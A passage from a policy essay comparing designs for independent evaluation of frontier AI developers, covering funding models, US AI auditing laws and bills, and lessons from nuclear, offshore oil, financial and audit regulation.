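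In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues call the FINRA model reasonable but object to leaving its details unsettled. They compare industry funding to the payments that compromised credit ratings. A public majority on the board may not prevent the same problem, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The body would also hold secrets from every leading developer, which would make it a target for spies. Foreign governments might not trust an American institution funded by American companies.

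Their alternative divides the work and the money into three parts:

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what counts as safe and adequately tested | A standards process outside industry's control | Neutral sources only, with no money from AI companies |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | AI companies |
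| Evaluating models | Institutions with a public purpose, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology | Not specified; companies would make multiyear commitments |

The first row directly addresses the problem of developers writing their own pass marks. Letting companies pay for tools is less dangerous, because many evaluators would use the same tools and could notice a flaw that favoured one company. This funding would still give industry some influence over what is easy to measure, so evaluators should be free to build their own tests.

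Nguyen and colleagues would also put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, which would cover models that the developer uses only internally. A company could then not quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other. It could still decline to renew both, so a legal duty would be stronger. Their plan covers who should define and test safety in much more detail than who should act when a model fails.

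### What American laws and bills require

American legislators have so far concentrated on deciding who may call themselves an independent evaluator. The main laws and bills are:

| Measure | Status | Which developers need an evaluation | Who approves evaluators | Provision on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | None; voluntary | Government Operations Agency | An IVO must demonstrate "independence", expertise and documented methods |
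| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 as a pilot | None; voluntary | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | The state approves the IVOs and sets the risk standards; companies would typically choose and pay |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No authority specified | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
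| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | Commerce Department | IVOs need a federal licence; developers would typically choose and pay |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026; the FRONTIER AI Act succeeded it | Frontier developers, twice a year | Primarily the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | IVOs need a federal licence and would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |

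Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the United States. An earlier version would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which assess the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. According to CIO Dive, the register comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

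Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both laws because they would set California's own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements. SB 813 would place little burden on OpenAI because it does not require developers to be evaluated, but the national rules OpenAI requested could burden it much more.

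Illinois has the strongest requirement among the enacted laws because it makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be financially independent. Its effect depends on what "financially independent" means in practice. An audit firm that earns $4 million of its $10 million revenue from one developer would have trouble passing any serious test of independence. A company as large as Accenture could easily pass a test based on the share of its income that comes from the developer, so a better rule would count all business between the auditor and the developer and take into account who chose the auditor.

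Ohio's bill HB 628 would require IVOs to be independent of the whole AI industry and would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its independence was compromised, but the licences are voluntary. The legislation therefore tends to be strict about either who needs an evaluation or the evaluator's independence, but not both. Illinois is the partial exception.

Licensing could still help by creating jobs for evaluators outside the developers. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the FRONTIER AI Act would make independent verification a field of its own and draw engineers, auditors and cybersecurity researchers into it. A shortage of people is one reason evaluators and developers are so closely connected, so a larger workforce could be valuable even if the first assessments were poor. It would be less valuable if the new evaluators learned the work by competing for developers' approval.

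The conditions for government action can also be too narrow. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator found that a developer's containment had failed repeatedly but could not show that a catastrophe was imminent, the government might have no grounds to act.

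### How the designs compare

Several of these designs could be combined. For example, a pooled fund could pay a supervisor with stop authority, and insurers could use the findings of an IVO they did not hire. A legislature could also fill a gap in one design with a provision from another, such as by adding the Gujarat rechecks to a regulatory market. The White House Accord is the baseline in the table.

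| Design | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | What secures access | Who receives or publishes findings | Who acts | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer's consent | Board committee receives them | Developer's management and board | Developer |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | State audit rules | Plant and regulator receive them | State regulator | State regulator |
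| Pooled fund | Fund's allocation committee | All covered companies, through compulsory fees | Law and binding arbitration | Officials receive the full report; the public gets a summary | Regulators and courts | Licensing body |
| Supervisor with stop authority | Someone other than the developer | Pooled fund | Contract at first, then law | Supervisor keeps the evidence and publishes any override | Supervisor, for listed actions | Someone other than the developer |
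| Regulatory market | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Private regulator's rules | Depends on the licence | Private regulator, with government above it | Developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Insurer, from premiums | Condition of cover | Insurer receives them | Insurer, through its price or a refusal | Insurer; the developer can switch insurers |
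| FINRA-style body | The body itself | AI industry | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US release | Unsettled | Unsettled | The body, under government supervision |

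## What separation costs and where it has failed

Most of these designs would separate the people who build AI systems, those who evaluate them and those who act on the evaluations. The United States introduced similar separations in nuclear power and offshore oil after critics accused regulators of serving the industries they oversaw, but it partly reversed both in 2025 and 2026.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

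In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave weapons and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC writes in its history of the period that the AEC put its military and promotional duties first and gradually lost credibility on safety.

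In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found signs that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still affected how the NRC regulated. It called for changes in organisation and procedures but considered a change in the NRC's attitudes more important. The NRC had inherited the AEC's safety staff, and four years at the new agency had not changed how they thought. The accident suggests that a new agency needs some staff from outside the old one. It doesn't prove that the split was a mistake, because an undivided AEC might have done worse.

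### The Minerals Management Service

Offshore oil regulation has gone back and forth between divided and combined agencies:

| Year | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | The Interior Department creates the Minerals Management Service (MMS) from work that two agencies had shared | Poor royalty collection, duplication and neglected tasks |
| 2010 to 2011 | Interior splits the MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue | Conflicts of interest |
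| 2026 | Interior recombines leasing and safety, leaving revenue separate | Duplication and the burden of coordination |

The 2010 split followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The MMS had sold drilling leases, collected royalties and inspected rigs. Critics argued that it had neglected safety because stricter inspections would have reduced drilling and revenue.

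The new safety bureau improved slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the spill. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) also reports that the bureau removed one of its own safeguards. In 2011 it had made its environmental staff report to headquarters so that regional managers could not sideline them, but in 2015 it put them back under the regional directors without assessing the risk. The bureau eventually carried out GAO's recommendations, and in 2021, ten years after the split, GAO took the restructuring of offshore oversight off its list of high-risk government activities.

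Five years later the Interior Department reversed much of the separation. In its July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department blamed the two-bureau structure for duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and said that inquiries into the spill had mainly faulted the companies, not the organisation of the MMS. However, the commission that investigated the disaster also found that combining leasing and safety caused "a confusion of goals that weakened the agency's effectiveness" (quoted in Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Even if the companies caused the accident, a weak regulator could have made it more likely.

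The administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, which will make the effect of the merger hard to isolate. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators warned the merger could weaken safety oversight. But Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought the new agency could still focus on safety if Interior designed it properly.

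### Whether combined duties explain poor performance

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the common belief that agencies regulate badly when they also have other duties. The evidence came from the White House budget office, which rated how well 1,062 federal programmes met their goals between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched the programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the ratings:

| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
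|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other duties | 38 | 47.9 |

After Carrigan accounted for budgets and political leanings, agencies with both kinds of duty still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, or about a fifth of their average score.

Carrigan found that staff uncertainty about conflicting goals accounted for only about 14% of the gap in performance. This estimate used government surveys that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, and employees of the combined agencies were less sure. The combined agencies also didn't seem to have sacrificed regulation to their other work, since both kinds of programme scored almost the same (49 and 48).

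Carrigan's explanation is that some duties are hard to perform well because they depend on one another. If so, splitting an agency would turn an internal coordination problem into one between two agencies. The data can't confirm this explanation, because Congress may have combined duties where the work was already difficult. The ratings also measured whether programmes met their stated goals, and a captured regulator could meet modest goals.

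After studying the MMS in detail, Carrigan doubted that revenue collection had corrupted safety regulation. The revenue staff worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf of Mexico, and used different computer systems. The stronger pressure came from politicians, and a separate safety bureau would have faced it too. Safety regulation was an important subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but of only one in the next 15, as Congress and successive presidents pushed for more drilling.

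This argument is less reassuring about leasing and safety, whose staff shared offices and worked closely. Carrigan accepts that this closeness made it possible for one task to crowd out another. The 2026 merger therefore recombines the two functions with the greater potential for conflict, while the function that seems to have done little harm stays separate.

Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is a better guide to which duties to separate. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they must take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency faces this conflict if it both promotes and polices a reactor builder, but not if it inspects a reactor and then orders the owner to fix it.

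The splits of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service both aimed to separate promoting an industry from overseeing it. Neither put sensing, evaluation and response in different bodies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still inspects plants, judges the findings and issues orders. The two cases are good precedents for separating the promotion of AI from its oversight. The US Commerce Department combines these roles, since it promotes the AI industry and hosts the government's AI testing centre. However, the cases give little support to the stronger claim that every oversight function needs its own body.

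### Warnings that stall between agencies

Britain divided financial oversight among three bodies in 1997. The Financial Services Authority supervised individual banks, the Bank of England watched the system as a whole and the Treasury controlled public money. After savers rushed to withdraw their deposits from Northern Rock in 2007, a parliamentary committee found that nobody had clearly been in charge. Britain abolished the authority in 2013 and moved most bank supervision into the Bank of England. But the committee also concluded that the authority had supervised Northern Rock badly, a failure that better coordination alone would not have fixed.

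Suppose a single AI regulator receives every warning but ignores 25% of them to avoid trouble with the industry. Three separate bodies together ignore only 5% for that reason, but each of the two handovers between them loses 10% of the warnings being passed on. The single body acts on 75% of warnings and the three bodies on 77%, so separation barely helps. If each handover lost only 2%, the three bodies would act on 91%.

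Separation can therefore be worth its drawbacks if the bodies hand over information well. Developers could send serious incident reports to all the bodies at once, so no office could block a warning by failing to forward it. One named official should be responsible for each warning until somebody formally closes it, which would make it harder for the bodies to blame one another.

Separating functions can also bring disagreements into the open. The US Federal Aviation Administration both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety. In Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*, the aviation researchers Clinton Oster and John Strong argue that splitting the two roles would expose the choice between safety and capacity to outside scrutiny, though it would not make the choice easier. The foundation has campaigned for such a split for decades. Its evidence that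 the agency treats its own controllers more leniently than airline pilots consists of a few selected incidents, but the argument about scrutiny does not depend on them.

### Distance, expertise and access

People who know an industry well often have friends in it. Staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies. An employee there told investigators that "almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies". Excluding former oil company workers would have reduced the favours, but also removed most of the people who knew how an offshore platform worked.

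An evaluator that keeps its distance from developers can also lose access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not let the UK's AI institute test their models before release, months after agreeing to do so. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has to stay close to that company. A legal right of access removes that need, so this problem makes separation unworkable only where access is voluntary.

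Expertise is harder to secure by law, and one way to economise on it is to reserve public experts for the tests that most need them. In 2024 Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues proposed this division for AI:

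| Who should do the work | Audits |
|---|---|
| Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, that need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings |
| Private auditors under public oversight | Audits of company governance and most security systems; standard tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs |

One study estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of public staff. That estimate assumed an American industry worth $25 billion, and the industry is now far larger. The study also can't show that public auditors find more problems, because it describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work.

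As of late 2026, private nonprofits are doing some of the work that Stein and colleagues would give to public bodies. METR and Apollo, for example, have done assessments inside OpenAI. Excluding these nonprofits until governments have hired enough experts would waste much of the available skill. A better transition would be to use teams of nonprofit evaluators and public officials, with the officials choosing the questions and receiving the evidence directly.

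### The leaked inspection lists

If developers no longer choose their evaluators, whoever does becomes a target. This happened to the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in the PCAOB's inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. An employee still at the PCAOB, who prosecutors said was seeking a job at KPMG, later leaked more lists.

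Senior KPMG staff used the lists to re-examine the chosen audits and revise the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017 after a partner flagged it. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training exams.

The lists were valuable because inspectors look at only a sample of audits. If they examine 50 out of 1,000, a firm that knows which 50 can fix those and neglect the rest. An AI developer could gain even more by training a model on leaked test questions.

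The PCAOB was legally separate from the firms it inspected and collected compulsory fees, but neither protected it from employees who wanted to work for those firms. Separation is still useful, because a secret list is easier to protect than the judgment of hundreds of evaluators hired by their clients. The evaluators' administrator could have software draw the sample at the last moment, record everyone who sees it and keep a second set of tests with another organisation. If a model did much better on the first set than on the second, officials would have reason to suspect a leak.

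A hostile government can also weaken an overseer by cutting its budget or changing its legal status. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped that provision. Multiyear funding would protect evaluators from a sudden cut, but no ordinary law can stop a later legislature from abolishing them.

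### Independence from politicians

A government can quickly regain control of an agency that Congress made independent, as it did with the NRC. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required the White House to review all draft rules. He also transferred some of the NRC's authority to the Department of Energy.

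Historically, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could license civilian reactors, according to E&E News' *Officials defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors*. The Department of Energy now authorises some experimental reactors under a pilot programme meant to speed up commercial licensing. Reactors that it clears can later receive a faster NRC review. The same department now promotes reactors and judges whether some of them are safe, which partly restores the combination of roles that Congress ended in 1974.

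These changes don't necessarily amount to industry capture, since a president may favour nuclear power without any pressure from reactor builders. Elected leaders are also entitled to decide how much risk the public should accept. After the first year of reform, the NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". The accident record will be part of the evidence for or against that claim, but accidents are too rare to provide an early answer.

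Oversight therefore needs to separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it, as well as separating evaluators from industry. Politicians could set the acceptable level of risk openly and in advance, while evaluators with fixed terms reported how large the risk was. A minister could still overrule the evaluators, but would have to publish the reasons. It would also help to fund some evaluators from outside government, because the administration that ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 could put pressure on any evaluator that depended on it for money.

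### Rules that protect large developers

A compulsory evaluation costing $5 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The larger company might welcome the rule for that reason.

Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to its competitors. However, the drop in the number of suppliers faded within the year, and privacy compliance differs from testing a frontier model.

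Much of the cost comes from the duty to evaluate, so a developer required to test its own models thoroughly would bear it too. Separation may even help small companies if it stops established developers from writing tests that suit their own methods. But extra agencies and repeated evaluations add costs, which the smallest companies are least able to afford.

California's SB 53 limits the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a smaller company could also train a dangerous model. Legislators could instead require evaluation based on a model's capabilities and set the fee as a share of the developer's revenue. At 0.1% of revenue, the two companies in the example would pay $10 million and $50,000. The large developer would subsidise the evaluation of its smaller competitors, so it would have less reason to lobby for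 needlessly expensive tests.

### When "capture" means disagreement

Critics have accused the NRC of opposite faults. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, charges that the agency gave in to the nuclear industry for nearly twenty years and left serious safety problems unfixed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) blames an "overly risk-averse culture" and points out that only two new reactors have started construction and entered commercial operation since 1978.

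Both claims could be partly right, since an agency can be lenient with existing plants and slow to license new ones. But neither a list of unfixed problems nor a count of reactors proves who influenced the NRC. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new plants. Opinions about regulators change with events. According to a Cato Institute review of the 2017 book based on Carrigan's dissertation, politicians generally praised the MMS until the Deepwater Horizon disaster, then blamed its design.

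Loose accusations of capture are a reason to demand better evidence before reorganising an agency, but they don't cast doubt on the bias measured in credit ratings or Gujarat's pollution audits. AI overseers could collect similar evidence by giving a second evaluator the same test records with the developer's name removed. If evaluators consistently judged the developers that paid them more leniently than the blind evaluators did, that would be some evidence of capture.

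Such comparisons would take time to reveal a modest bias. Suppose an evaluator softens one finding in five and the blind reviewer always notices. After three comparisons, there would still be a 51% chance that none had revealed a softened finding, and after ten, about an 11% chance.
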